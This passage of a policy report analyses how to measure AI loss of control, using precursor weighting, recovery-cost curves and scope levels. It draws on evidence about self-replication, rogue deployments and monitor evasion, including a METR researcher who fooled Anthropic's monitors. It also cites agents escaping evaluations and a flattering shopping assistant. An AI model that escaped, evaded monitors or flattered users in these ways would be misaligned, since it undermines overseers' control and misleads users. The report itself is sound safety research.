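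Defenders of the broad view can reply that the count is only a starting point for analysis. Nuclear analysts treat some minor faults as precursors, which are events that went partway through an accident sequence before something stopped them. In the earlier example of a reactor that loses grid power, suppose the generators also fail but the crew restores cooling. The core is undamaged, but the crew had a one in ten chance of failing, so the event was much closer to an accident than a generator failing a routine test while the grid is working.

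The same approach can turn a list of AI incidents into an estimate:

estimated frequency of irrecoverable loss = Σₖ (probability that incident k would have become irrecoverable) ÷ years of observation

If analysts gave each plain escape in the invented year a one-in-a-million chance of becoming irrecoverable, each case of copied weights a one-in-1,000 chance, and each other incident a one-in-100,000 chance, the sum would be about 0.0025 a year, or one irrecoverable loss in roughly 400 years. The two cases of copied weights make up less than 1% of the incidents but about 80% of the estimate. SB 53 would not require a report on either, because nobody was hurt, but it would require one on the incident that injured a patient, which adds almost nothing to the estimate. Although it is sensible for a public safety law to use injury as a test, injury is a poor guide to how close people came to losing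 control permanently.

Weighting incidents this way requires detailed reports. The European Commission's code calls for the chain of events, a root-cause analysis and details of any safeguards that failed or that the model bypassed, which is roughly what an analyst would need to place an incident on an event tree. A California report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The California reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the annual summaries due from January 2027 will be anonymised and aggregated, so outside researchers may be unable to do the weighting themselves. Ziosi likewise concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

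The reply depends on accurate probabilities, and for AI these would at present be largely guesswork. Raising the figure for copied weights from one in 1,000 to one in 100 would raise the total about eightfold. Data on mild incidents could improve some estimates, such as how often monitors miss an escape, but the data would come from earlier models, and a more capable model might get past a safeguard that stopped its predecessor.

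Some routes to permanent loss may also produce no precursors. Clumsy systems are the most likely to be caught, so they would dominate any register of incidents. A model that behaved well until it could defeat a shutdown might never appear in the register, and a regulator could see recorded incidents fall while the risk from such models grew. Precursor counts are therefore better evidence about accidents that develop through visible failures than about systems that conceal their aims.

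## The view that loss of control is measured by the cost of recovery

Some researchers grade loss-of-control events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. This leads towards a scale based on the cost of recovery, meaning the money, time, damage and lost services that regaining control would require. Such a scale would distinguish an engineer stopping a runaway agent by cancelling its password from a government stopping one by disconnecting a national network. The broadest legal definitions treat these two events alike, and a count of permanent losses leaves out both because control was regained.

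### Apollo Research's three degrees

In November 2025, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a "playbook" for policymakers that includes a detailed grading of loss of control. Stix and colleagues first looked for a common definition of the term and found none. Existing definitions differ on how capable the system must be, on whether people lose control or only oversight, and on whether people can regain control. Other industries did not supply a common definition either. For a car, loss of control is a swerve off the driver's intended path, while in the nuclear industry it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

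They therefore turned to the scenarios that researchers describe when writing about the danger. From 130 works, they kept passages that gave a detailed story or argument about how an AI system could cause some outcome, and that fitted at least one of the four definitions in the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the 2025 safety report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus. That left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of these end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

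The team scored each scenario on two axes. Severity is the number of people affected and how badly. Persistence is the difficulty of stopping both the AI system and the harmful process it has started. Stopping the harm is like halting a row of falling dominoes partway, without having to stand the fallen ones up again. Stix and colleagues used economic damage as a proxy for both, on the grounds that disasters which hurt more people, or last longer, generally cost more. They converted the damage into a score from 0 to 100:

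score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. Damage of $1 million scores 41, $1 billion scores 61 and $550 trillion scores 100. Two boundaries divide the scale into three degrees.

| Degree | What it covers | Economic damage | Score | Scenarios found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below $1.4 billion | Below 62 | 0 |
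| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to an existential catastrophe | From 62 to below 100 | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 100 | 4 |

The lower boundary comes from a 2011 U.S. Department of Homeland Security assessment, which set the losses at which various hazards become national-level events. The threshold for a cyberattack on data was $1 billion, about $1.4 billion after inflation. A coding agent that deleted a company's database against instructions falls well below that threshold, so Stix and colleagues call it a deviation and reserve "loss of control" for the two higher degrees. They also argue that the EU code should exclude such cases. The code's phrase about reliably directing a model would cover them, but the code classifies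 loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market.

In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, severely slowing work at hospitals and ports. People eventually take the affected systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Stix and colleagues warn that none of the boundaries is exact, and the lower one could easily have been different. They chose the highest figure available, but the same 2011 assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. They describe the upper boundary as illustrative. The scale needs a top, so it gives extinction a finite price, which makes extinction only about 880 times as bad as an event that scores 80. That ratio comes from the design of the scale and is not a finding about extinction.

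They also infer that researchers do not use "loss of control" to mean minor events, since no scenario fell into the deviation category. This is weak evidence because they chose works about the implications of future AI progress, and someone warning about future AI has little reason to describe a deleted database at length.

A more serious problem for measuring recovery is that each scenario has the same score for severity and persistence. The scenarios rarely include how hard the harm would be to stop, so the team used one estimate of damage for both. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal, and the second axis adds no information. Stix and colleagues accept that the two quantities are not always equivalent. For example, trading agents might destroy billions of dollars in minutes and then stop as soon as an exchange suspends trading, while a dormant copy hidden on millions of home computers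 might do no damage and still be very expensive to remove. An analyst measuring the cost of recovery has to count only what regaining control requires, excluding the damage the system does.

### What regaining control might involve

Gruetzemacher adopts the safety report's distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, and sorts containment measures into three classes that differ in severity by very roughly an order of magnitude. Class 0 measures disrupt no more than a single data centre, Class 1 measures restrict computing and networks more widely, and Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity.

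*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, examines three extreme measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect. The first is to shut down the internet. The second is to release specialised AI tools against the rogue system, which might be "digital vermin" that compete with it for computing resources or a "hunter/killer" that seeks out its copies. The third is to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the Earth.

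| Measure | Judgement of feasibility | Judgement of collateral damage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate or switch off a system within one facility | Developers can do it without outside help | No significant loss of infrastructure | Gruetzemacher |
| Shut down cloud regions, divide or disconnect networks, recall robots | Works only if the system depends on machines the authorities can reach | Severe, including possible collapse of supply chains | Gruetzemacher |
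| Release specialised AI tools | Speculative, with uncertain effect on a sophisticated system | More targeted, but the tools might themselves escape control | Vermeer |
| Shut down the global internet | Formidable barriers; unlikely to be fully effective | Severe disruption of essential services | Vermeer |
| Shut down power and production | Needs high confidence in the threat and the highest political approval | Catastrophic, with billions of people likely to lose medical, food or water supplies | Gruetzemacher |
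| Electromagnetic pulse | Effect on electronics highly uncertain | Massive damage to power grids and a risk of nuclear war | Vermeer |

A recovery measure can be more destructive without being more likely to work. The electromagnetic pulse is among the most destructive measures in the table, yet Vermeer doubts that it would reliably disable computers, because buildings and modern devices provide some protection. He adds that the pulse would have to damage the AI system more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting it. If the system survived on shielded machines or restored itself from backups, people would have wrecked the computers and power supplies they needed for their next attempt. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI system that has already spread worldwide.

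Gruetzemacher is less pessimistic about partial measures. He notes that authorities could disrupt a rogue system without shutting down the whole internet, although its copies would probably keep spreading. He would use hunter/killer tools mainly to remove a system after people had contained it, because they cannot cut off its power or computing as quickly as a direct shutdown could.

The cost of recovery also depends on whether the system resists. For accidental losses of control, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Operators could reset them soon after the agents stop interacting. If a system is working to evade control, he would keep each measure in place until people had verified that the system was contained. A network shutdown that would last minutes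 after an accident might then last weeks, and he thinks even a few days without digital infrastructure could severely disrupt supply chains.

Gruetzemacher expects a large jump in the cost of recovery once an incident spreads beyond a single data centre, because the system has then probably spread much further, and few incidents would require closing only two or three data centres. Delay could cause a similar jump. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

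They also find no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Gruetzemacher suggests that authorities should use a class of measures only when the damage from the incident is of the same order as the damage the measures would cause. If authorities followed this rule, a highly damaging recovery would also be evidence that the incident was dangerous. Governments might also refuse to use an effective measure even though they could withstand the damage it would cause, but that is a different failure from having no effective measure.

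### Farmer's curve for reactors

Nuclear engineers have a way of assessing events that range from trivial to catastrophic without first dividing them into classes. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on the frequency of reactor accidents that depended on their size. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's January 1981 review, *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Farmer plotted the amount of radioactive iodine-131 an accident released against its yearly frequency and drew a line across the chart. Only accidents below the line were acceptable.

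Both axes were logarithmic, and the line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare (10^1.5 ≈ 32). Suppose the line allowed a release of 1,000 curies, the unit of radioactivity Farmer used, once in 1,000 years. It would then allow 10,000 curies once in about 32,000 years and 100,000 curies once in a million years. The average yearly releases from these three accidents would be 1, 0.32 and 0.1 curies, so the largest accident would contribute the least. Later British papers gave the line a slope of −1, which makes the three contributions equal.

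Farmer expected only a few of a reactor's possible accidents to lie near the line, and he paired the line with an overall criterion of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year. The line itself did not limit deaths, which had to be calculated separately because the number from a given release depends on how many people live nearby. Beattie (1975) calculated the risk to the individual most at risk from a reactor that met Farmer's line, and suggested that it would be negligible.

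In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell describe curves like Farmer's as a way to show that certain "foreseen risks" are unacceptable. Accidents that nobody has foreseen do not appear on the chart, which may leave out much of the risk from AI.

### A cost curve for AI

An AI analyst can replace the iodine with the cost of recovery. Farmer's line is a limit for judging accidents one at a time, whereas a risk measure needs the total frequency of events above a given size. The analyst can calculate this by adding frequencies:

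F(c) = the sum of the yearly frequencies of all events whose cost of recovery is greater than c

No published source appears to plot losses of control over AI in this way. The four events below and their costs and frequencies are invented.

| Event | How people regain control | Cost of recovery | Frequency a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored command: an agent keeps working after staff tell it to stop | The developer revokes its access | $50,000 | 10 |
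| Cloud escape: an agent spreads through one region of a cloud service | The provider closes the region for two days | $200 million | 0.1 |
| International escape: copies run in several countries | Governments disconnect national networks for a week | $300 billion | 0.001 |
| Infrastructure takeover: copies control power stations and factories | No available action works | No finite value | 0.0001 |

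Adding the frequencies gives the curve.

| Cost of recovery, c | Events that cost more than c | F(c), a year | About once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | All four | 10.1011 | 5 weeks |
| $1 million | All except the ignored command | 0.1011 | 10 years |
| $140 million | All except the ignored command | 0.1011 | 10 years |
| $1.4 billion | International escape and infrastructure takeover | 0.0011 | 900 years |
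| $100 billion | International escape and infrastructure takeover | 0.0011 | 900 years |
| $1 trillion | Infrastructure takeover | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Any higher finite cost | Infrastructure takeover | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |

The curve falls in steps and then levels off at 0.0001 a year, which is the frequency of irrecoverable loss. It never reaches zero because the cost of recovering from the infrastructure takeover exceeds any finite amount.

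Any yes-or-no measure based on the difficulty of recovery corresponds to one point on this curve. The analyst chooses a cost C, treats any recovery that costs more than C as no recovery, and reports F(C). Apollo Research's lower boundary is $1.4 billion in total damage. If C is set at that amount for the cost of recovery instead, control is lost about once in 900 years. Raising C without limit leaves only the losses that people cannot reverse at any price. Setting C at zero counts every event that took any effort to stop, which comes close to the broadest legal definitions. California's test of death or injury does not correspond to any point on the curve, because an agent can kill someone and still be cheap to switch off.

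Rejecting a response, such as a nationwide power cut, because it is too harmful also limits the acceptable cost of recovery. Two analysts who agree on every event and its cost of recovery can therefore still disagree about how often control is lost if they set different limits.

### What the curve adds

The main advantage of the curve is that nobody has to defend a single threshold. If the analyst had started from the homeland security assessment's $100 million threshold, the same inflation adjustment would give about $140 million instead of $1.4 billion. The cloud escape would then count as a loss, and the reported frequency would be about 90 times higher. With the full curve, a reader can see both results and why they differ.

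The curve is flat between $200 million and $300 billion, so every cutoff in that range gives the same answer. If Gruetzemacher is right that costs jump once an incident spreads beyond a single data centre, a real curve would also have a flat stretch. A regulator who needed a yes-or-no measure could put the cutoff there without having to settle on an exact figure.

The curve can also show improvements that a single number would not. Gruetzemacher wants governments to make food, medicine and power supplies more robust, in preparation for the damage their own containment measures would cause. If these preparations cut the recovery cost of the international escape from $300 billion to $100 billion, they would save an average of $200 million a year, but they would not change the frequency of losses above $1.4 billion or of permanent loss. Gruetzemacher also thinks leaders are more likely to order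 a shutdown if they know that society can withstand it.

Other preparations could turn an impossible recovery into an expensive one. If they allowed people to reverse the infrastructure takeover for $5 trillion, the frequency of permanent loss in this model would fall to zero. The frequency of losses above $1.4 billion would again stay the same, so a government that tracked only that number would see no benefit from removing the worst outcome.

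### Prices nobody has paid

Estimates of the highest recovery costs are guesses. The clean-up costs of computer worms give some guide to the cost of modest recoveries, but nobody has disconnected several national networks to stop an AI system. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as senior American officials, recommended a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises can show which response leaders might choose, but they can't establish its cost.

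An imprecise cost estimate matters only when its range includes a threshold that somebody cares about. If experts estimate that the international escape would cost between $30 billion and $3 trillion, the frequency of losses above $1.4 billion is 0.0011 a year wherever the cost falls in that range. But the frequency of losses above $1 trillion could be either 0.0001 or 0.0011 a year.

Uncertainty about whether a measure would work is harder to handle, because it also affects the frequency of permanent loss. Suppose disconnecting the networks has a 60% chance of ending the international escape. If it fails, governments cut the power at a further cost of $2 trillion, and this has a 75% chance of working. The analyst should then split the event, which has a frequency of 0.001 a year, into three: one with a frequency of 0.0006 that costs $300 billion, one with a frequency of 0.0003 that costs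 $2.3 trillion, and one with a frequency of 0.0001 that is irrecoverable. This split doubles the total frequency of permanent loss to 0.0002 a year.

Impossible recoveries cause a different problem because they have no price. The curve is little affected, since the analyst only has to know that the cost is higher than any figure on the axis, but an average cost becomes meaningless. The three recoverable events in the original example cost about $320 million a year on average, and including the infrastructure takeover makes the total infinite. If the analyst valued the takeover at $550 trillion, the top of Stix and colleagues' scale, it would add $55 billion a year, about 170 times as much as the other three events combined. The average would then depend almost entirely on an illustrative number. It is better to report the curve up to some high cost and give the frequency of permanent loss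 separately.

The cost of recovery also depends on how quickly and reliably the recovery has to work. Removing every copy of a model within a day would usually cost more than removing them over a year, and a 99% chance of success would cost more than a 50% chance. The curve therefore removes the need to choose a maximum cost, but it still requires the time limit and probability threshold that complicate the definition of irrecoverable loss.

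Finally, the analyst has to add up very different kinds of loss. Griesmeyer and Okrent caution that the effects of an accident are hard to convert into a single unit such as money, and that analysts often fail to state the tenuous assumptions they use to do it. According to the NRC, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards attempted the conversion openly in 1980, when it proposed that nuclear plants should spend up to $1 million to avert a delayed cancer death and $5 million to avert an early death, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once. It would also have allowed plants to spend up to twice the expected saving to prevent economic losses, partly because some damage cannot be quantified.

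Farmer avoided most of this by measuring accidents in curies. An analyst of AI risk could similarly draw separate curves for days of lost internet service, days without electricity and money spent on repairs. Anyone who wanted a single curve could then choose prices for the lost days, and anyone who disagreed could change those prices without estimating the events again.

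## Running copies, model weights and developers as levels of loss

The chance and cost of recovery depend on the scope level, which is what has escaped control: a running copy, the model's weights, the developer's systems, or society's use of AI. For example, police might switch off every server that runs an escaped model but miss a hard disk that holds its weights. They would have regained control of the running copies but not of the weights, because anyone who found the disk and had a powerful enough computer could start the model again.

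| Scope level | What humans must still be able to do | Who can do it | What would end that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copy | Find the copy and stop it | Its operator, the owner of the machine, or an authority that can give them orders | Copies run on machines nobody can identify or reach, or multiply faster than people remove them |
| Weights | Change, withdraw or delete every copy of the model | The developer, while it holds the only copies | Theft, a leak, a model copying its own weights out, or open release |
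| Developer's systems | Give a stop command and confirm that it worked | The developer's staff, or failing them whoever controls the building's power | An intruder or a model takes over the systems that carry the command |
| Society's use of AI | Withdraw AI from essential services and keep the services going | Governments and the organisations that run the services | Long dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher treats as an accidental loss of control |

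No published framework appears to use exactly these four levels.

### How one level can fail while another holds

A developer that keeps its weights private usually lets customers use the model through an API, which passes their requests to the developer's own servers. An agent built on such a model may escape to a stranger's machine while the weights stay on those servers. The agent still needs a reply from the servers at every step, so it stops if the developer cuts off the account.

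Retraining is no longer a full remedy once the weights are on someone else's computer, because the developer can retrain its own version but not the other copies. According to Bengio and colleagues, there was no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Even after a theft, people may be able to halt the model wherever it runs, because it needs specialised hardware that somebody owns and powers.

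A developer whose own systems are compromised may be unable to trust its stop commands. A stop command depends on login systems, software that assigns work to thousands of processors, and monitors that report what is running. An intruder with administrator rights, whether a person or an AI system, could make a job appear to have stopped while it continued elsewhere in the data centre. Staff would then need evidence from outside the compromised machines, such as a drop in the building's electricity use, or would have to pull out cables. No published evaluation appears to test whether stop commands still work after this kind of compromise.

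The closest evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

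A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore thinks it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they rely on written reasoning for difficult tasks, which developers can monitor.

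These findings have limits. The companies took part voluntarily and could have withdrawn without public notice. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. The assessment ended in March 2026, before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

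### Open releases and the weights level

Nobody can retrieve model weights that strangers have already copied, but some developers publish their weights on purpose. A measure of irrecoverable loss at the weights level could therefore count deliberate releases as losses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI could not reverse that release, whereas a developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch or withdraw it.

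Some partial remedies exist. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a determined person can use a copy stored elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in the weights and methods for identifying a variant's base model. These could help a developer recognise a copy, but not delete it. The same framework discusses staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access while watching how people use the model. The developer keeps the ability to stop only until the weights become public, which *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats as the critical boundary.

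The chance of recovering every public copy is therefore close to zero, no matter how much time people have to try. If irrecoverable loss meant only that the developer could not recall the weights, every open release would count. Suppose developers publish 300 open models a year and thieves steal one closed model every ten years. The measure would be 300.1 losses a year, nearly all of them deliberate, and it would mostly track how often developers publish open models.

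There is still a case for counting these releases, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. OpenAI reported that versions of its gpt-oss models fine-tuned for harmful use did not reach its threshold for high capability, but someone could later make such a model dangerous by giving it better tools. The event tree should therefore include open release as a branch, since it makes recovery less likely on every path that follows. The tree should continue past that branch, because on most of those paths the people running the model can still switch it off.

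### A condition that excludes ordinary releases

A narrower definition would count a loss at the weights level only if the developer cannot recall the weights and a harmful system is running on them without a cooperative operator, meaning someone who can stop the system and would do so if asked. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server would normally be a cooperative operator, so its use of the model would not count as a loss. The 2026 safety report's phrase "outside of anyone's control" also excludes the hospital's use, as does METR's definition of a rogue deployment.

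In the invented example, suppose an open release has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to such a system, and a theft has a one-in-100 chance. The figure for theft is higher because closed models are more capable on average, and thieves can remove their safeguards. The 300 releases then contribute 0.0003 a year and the thefts 0.001, for a total of 0.0013, or about one loss every 770 years. Thefts account for about three-quarters of the total, although they are 3,000 times rarer than releases.

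The probability assigned to a release should cover only the danger it adds to that from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk and warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of the 300 releases added a 1 in 10,000 chance, together they would add 0.03 expected losses of control a year, or one in about 33 years.

Requiring that a copy run without a cooperative operator makes the measure more useful but less clear. A release has a date and a download page, so anyone can count it. But nobody can monitor open models centrally, so such a copy could run without anyone knowing. An analyst would have to estimate how often this happens instead of counting events.

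"Harmful" also needs a threshold, and it brings part of a Level 3 question into a Level 2 measure. If the analyst counted only systems that had already caused harm, the measure would miss a system that had escaped permanently but not yet done damage. Defining "harmful" as "likely to cause serious harm if it keeps running" would include that system, but the analyst would then have to forecast harm instead of observing it.

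Criminal use is harder to classify. Someone who launches an AI system that copies itself has given it permission to run, so the launch is not a rogue deployment in METR's sense. The system is also still under the launcher's control while they can call it off. But a criminal who refuses to stop it is not a cooperative operator, so the narrower definition would count it. That is appropriate if the measure is about what the rest of society can stop, but the total would then include crimes in which the AI does exactly what someone wants.

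### Whether a system could keep itself running

How often the condition is met depends largely on whether an AI system could keep running without anyone willing to host it, pay for it or restart it. METR described this danger in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* how company policies have since changed. Anthropic first made autonomous replication a threshold for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

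Measured ability rose over much of the same period. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills of replication, such as passing banks' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of its 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

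These results come from simplified tasks in controlled settings. Models did best at the early steps, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Success rates on individual steps also overstate a model's chance of completing the whole process. If a system needed to complete four steps and had an independent 60% chance at each, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI therefore does not treat success on individual steps as proof that a model can replicate, though it does treat failure on them as evidence that it cannot.

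In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported a test of the whole sequence. They instructed each model to break into a second machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the copy to answer requests.

| Model carrying out the task | Weights it copied | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | An open model's | 6% | 6% |
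| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | An open model's | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | An open model's | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | An open model's | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | Its own | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | Its own | 33% | 27% |

In a separate trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on one machine and spread to three more, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one prompt and no further human help. The researchers ended the trial while the last copy was still working and could have continued.

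The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. A measure tied to the escaped model's weights would miss these copies. A developer could keep its own weights safe, cut off the agent's access, and still leave behind working copies of another company's model. Some agents downloaded the open weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across. For a system built on an open model, the public download page can act as a backup that responders cannot reliably remove.

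The experiment made replication easier than it would be in real conditions. Each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers gave the agent its address. The target also needed processors powerful enough to run the model, which few internet-facing servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. They tested only whether models could replicate when told to, and they note that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. METR likewise knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

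Later copies succeeded less often. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, excluding refusals, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With one attempt at each stage, the whole chain would succeed about one time in 1,000. But a system can keep trying, and a copy with a 9% chance per attempt has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 independent attempts. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) similarly reports that individual agents in an isolated virtual network often failed to break into machines, but the population was resilient because the remaining copies could keep returning to difficult targets.

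Spreading is not the same as surviving while people remove copies. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) proposes that persistence becomes practical when copies appear faster than people take them down. That criterion does not guarantee survival, because a small population can die out by bad luck. Suppose each copy starts new ones at an average rate s, and people remove each copy at an average rate r. If s is greater than r and both stay constant, a standard result for random growth gives:

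chance that responders eventually remove every copy = (r ÷ s)ⁿ

where n is the number of copies at the start. If each copy produces 0.3 new copies a day and people remove 0.2 of the existing copies a day, responders have a 67% chance of eliminating a single copy and its descendants. The chance falls to 44% with two copies and to 2% with ten. If these rates represent the best available response, then with p at 50% and no time limit, one copy is recoverable and two are lost. In practice the rates would change as responders learned, suitable machines ran out or the system got better at hiding.

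No published experiment appears to show a system surviving for long while people try to remove it. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, found significant obstacles to persistence, including models' difficulty retaining information over a long task. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it omits the systems with the highest success rates. They also note that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, so evidence of long-term survival may have to come from real incidents.

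### Which view suits each level

Running copies best fit the view that control is lost when oversight becomes unreliable, because operators routinely stop copies and can record how often a stop command fails. This would change if a population of copies found its own machines and survived for weeks while a competent team tried to stop it, because permanent loss would then be realistic at this level. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. A more informative test would replace that process with people who investigate and change their methods.

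For model weights, loss of control is best defined as having no way to regain it, provided the measure also requires that the system is harmful and has no cooperative operator. Without that condition, the measure would simply count publications of weights. This definition would no longer be the best choice if published weights could be reliably disabled remotely, because an open release would then be recoverable with some effort. If harmful systems rarely ran for long without an operator, measuring loss at the weights level would add little to a count of running copies.

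For a developer's systems, it is more informative to measure how disruptive recovery would be. Staff can usually replace compromised machines and restore clean software, so incidents differ mainly in how much staff have to shut down and for how long. Society's dependence on AI is also a matter of degree, so the same measure suits it. METR tentatively plans to repeat its assessment in late 2026. If it finds that agents could keep a rogue deployment running through a high-priority shutdown, a developer's systems could also be lost irrecoverably, unless someone outside the company could still cut off the power.

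## How loss of control relates in time to misaligned deployment and to harm

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. Suppose a shopping assistant has learned to flatter customers because that earned it high ratings in training. Its aims conflict with its developer's from the first day of deployment, but the developer can retrain it as soon as someone notices the flattery. The misaligned deployment might last three years, with the developer in control throughout.

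A model can also go wrong when its goals are what its developer intended. Stix and colleagues divide the triggers of a loss of control into misalignment, in which a system's goals depart from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working properly for some other reason. They give a harmless example of a pure malfunction. When users asked some of OpenAI's early GPT models what a certain rare string of characters referred to, the models explained the word "distribute".

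Stix and colleagues argue that a trigger leads to a loss of control only in a "state of vulnerability", where a system already has, or could obtain, the capabilities, resources and permissions it would need. For example, a fault might cause a loss of control in a model that manages a data centre but not in one that can only draft emails. Society could live in this state for years before anything went wrong. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic competition to create this state, and they think a loss of control would then be very likely sooner or later. Even if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions would remain, and nobody can prove in advance that a system has no undiscovered faults.

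This argument shows that the chance of losing control is above zero, but not how soon to expect it. At a constant 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance over a century is about 1%. If improving safeguards kept lowering the yearly chance fast enough, the cumulative chance might never come close to 100%.

### Four orders of events

The nuclear analogy suggests that deployment comes first, then loss of control, then harm. Suppose a company starts using a misaligned coding model in January. The model works well, so staff give it access to more of their systems, and it secretly puts copies of itself on machines abroad. By the time an engineer discovers the copies in September, there are too many to remove. Two years later the copies take over a power company's control systems to secure their electricity supply, and people die in the blackouts that follow.

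Stix and colleagues call the interval before the harm "suspended" loss of control, whether the system is still gathering resources or safeguards are holding it back. A frequency estimate has to separate these cases, because the first may already be irrecoverable, while in the second people still have control. Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no obvious moment when control ended.

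Serious harm can also come before the permanent loss of control. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out an argument in which people deploy misaligned systems, the systems do enormous damage, and people then fail to stop them from taking over. In this scenario, people get a warning while they can still act on it.

A developer may lose control of a model before deploying it. Deployment includes use inside the company, but not training runs or safety tests. For example, a model still in training could find a flaw in its isolated environment and copy its weights to outside computers. If the developer then cancelled the release but could not find the copies, it would have lost control of a model it never deployed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety evaluation in July and got past the network limits on a training run in September, although people could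 still stop them both times.

Control could be lost without misalignment. Suppose a maintenance system updates the controllers in thousands of water-treatment plants, and a software fault makes it replace the passwords operators use to send commands, then delete the only record of the new ones. The system goes on treating water as instructed, but nobody can halt or change it, and replacing the controllers would take longer than the stated period.

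People can lose control of an AI system without any malfunction if they cede it passively. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a path in which people hand important decisions to AI, their influence weakens, and they eventually have no realistic way to take the decisions back. For example, a country might let an AI system run its power grid and pensions for 30 years, until no one remembers how to do the work and every possible replacement depends on the same system. This path conflicts with Stix and colleagues' claim that a loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. However, they left human disempowerment out of their study because it was too uncertain, so their claim covers only the scenarios they considered.

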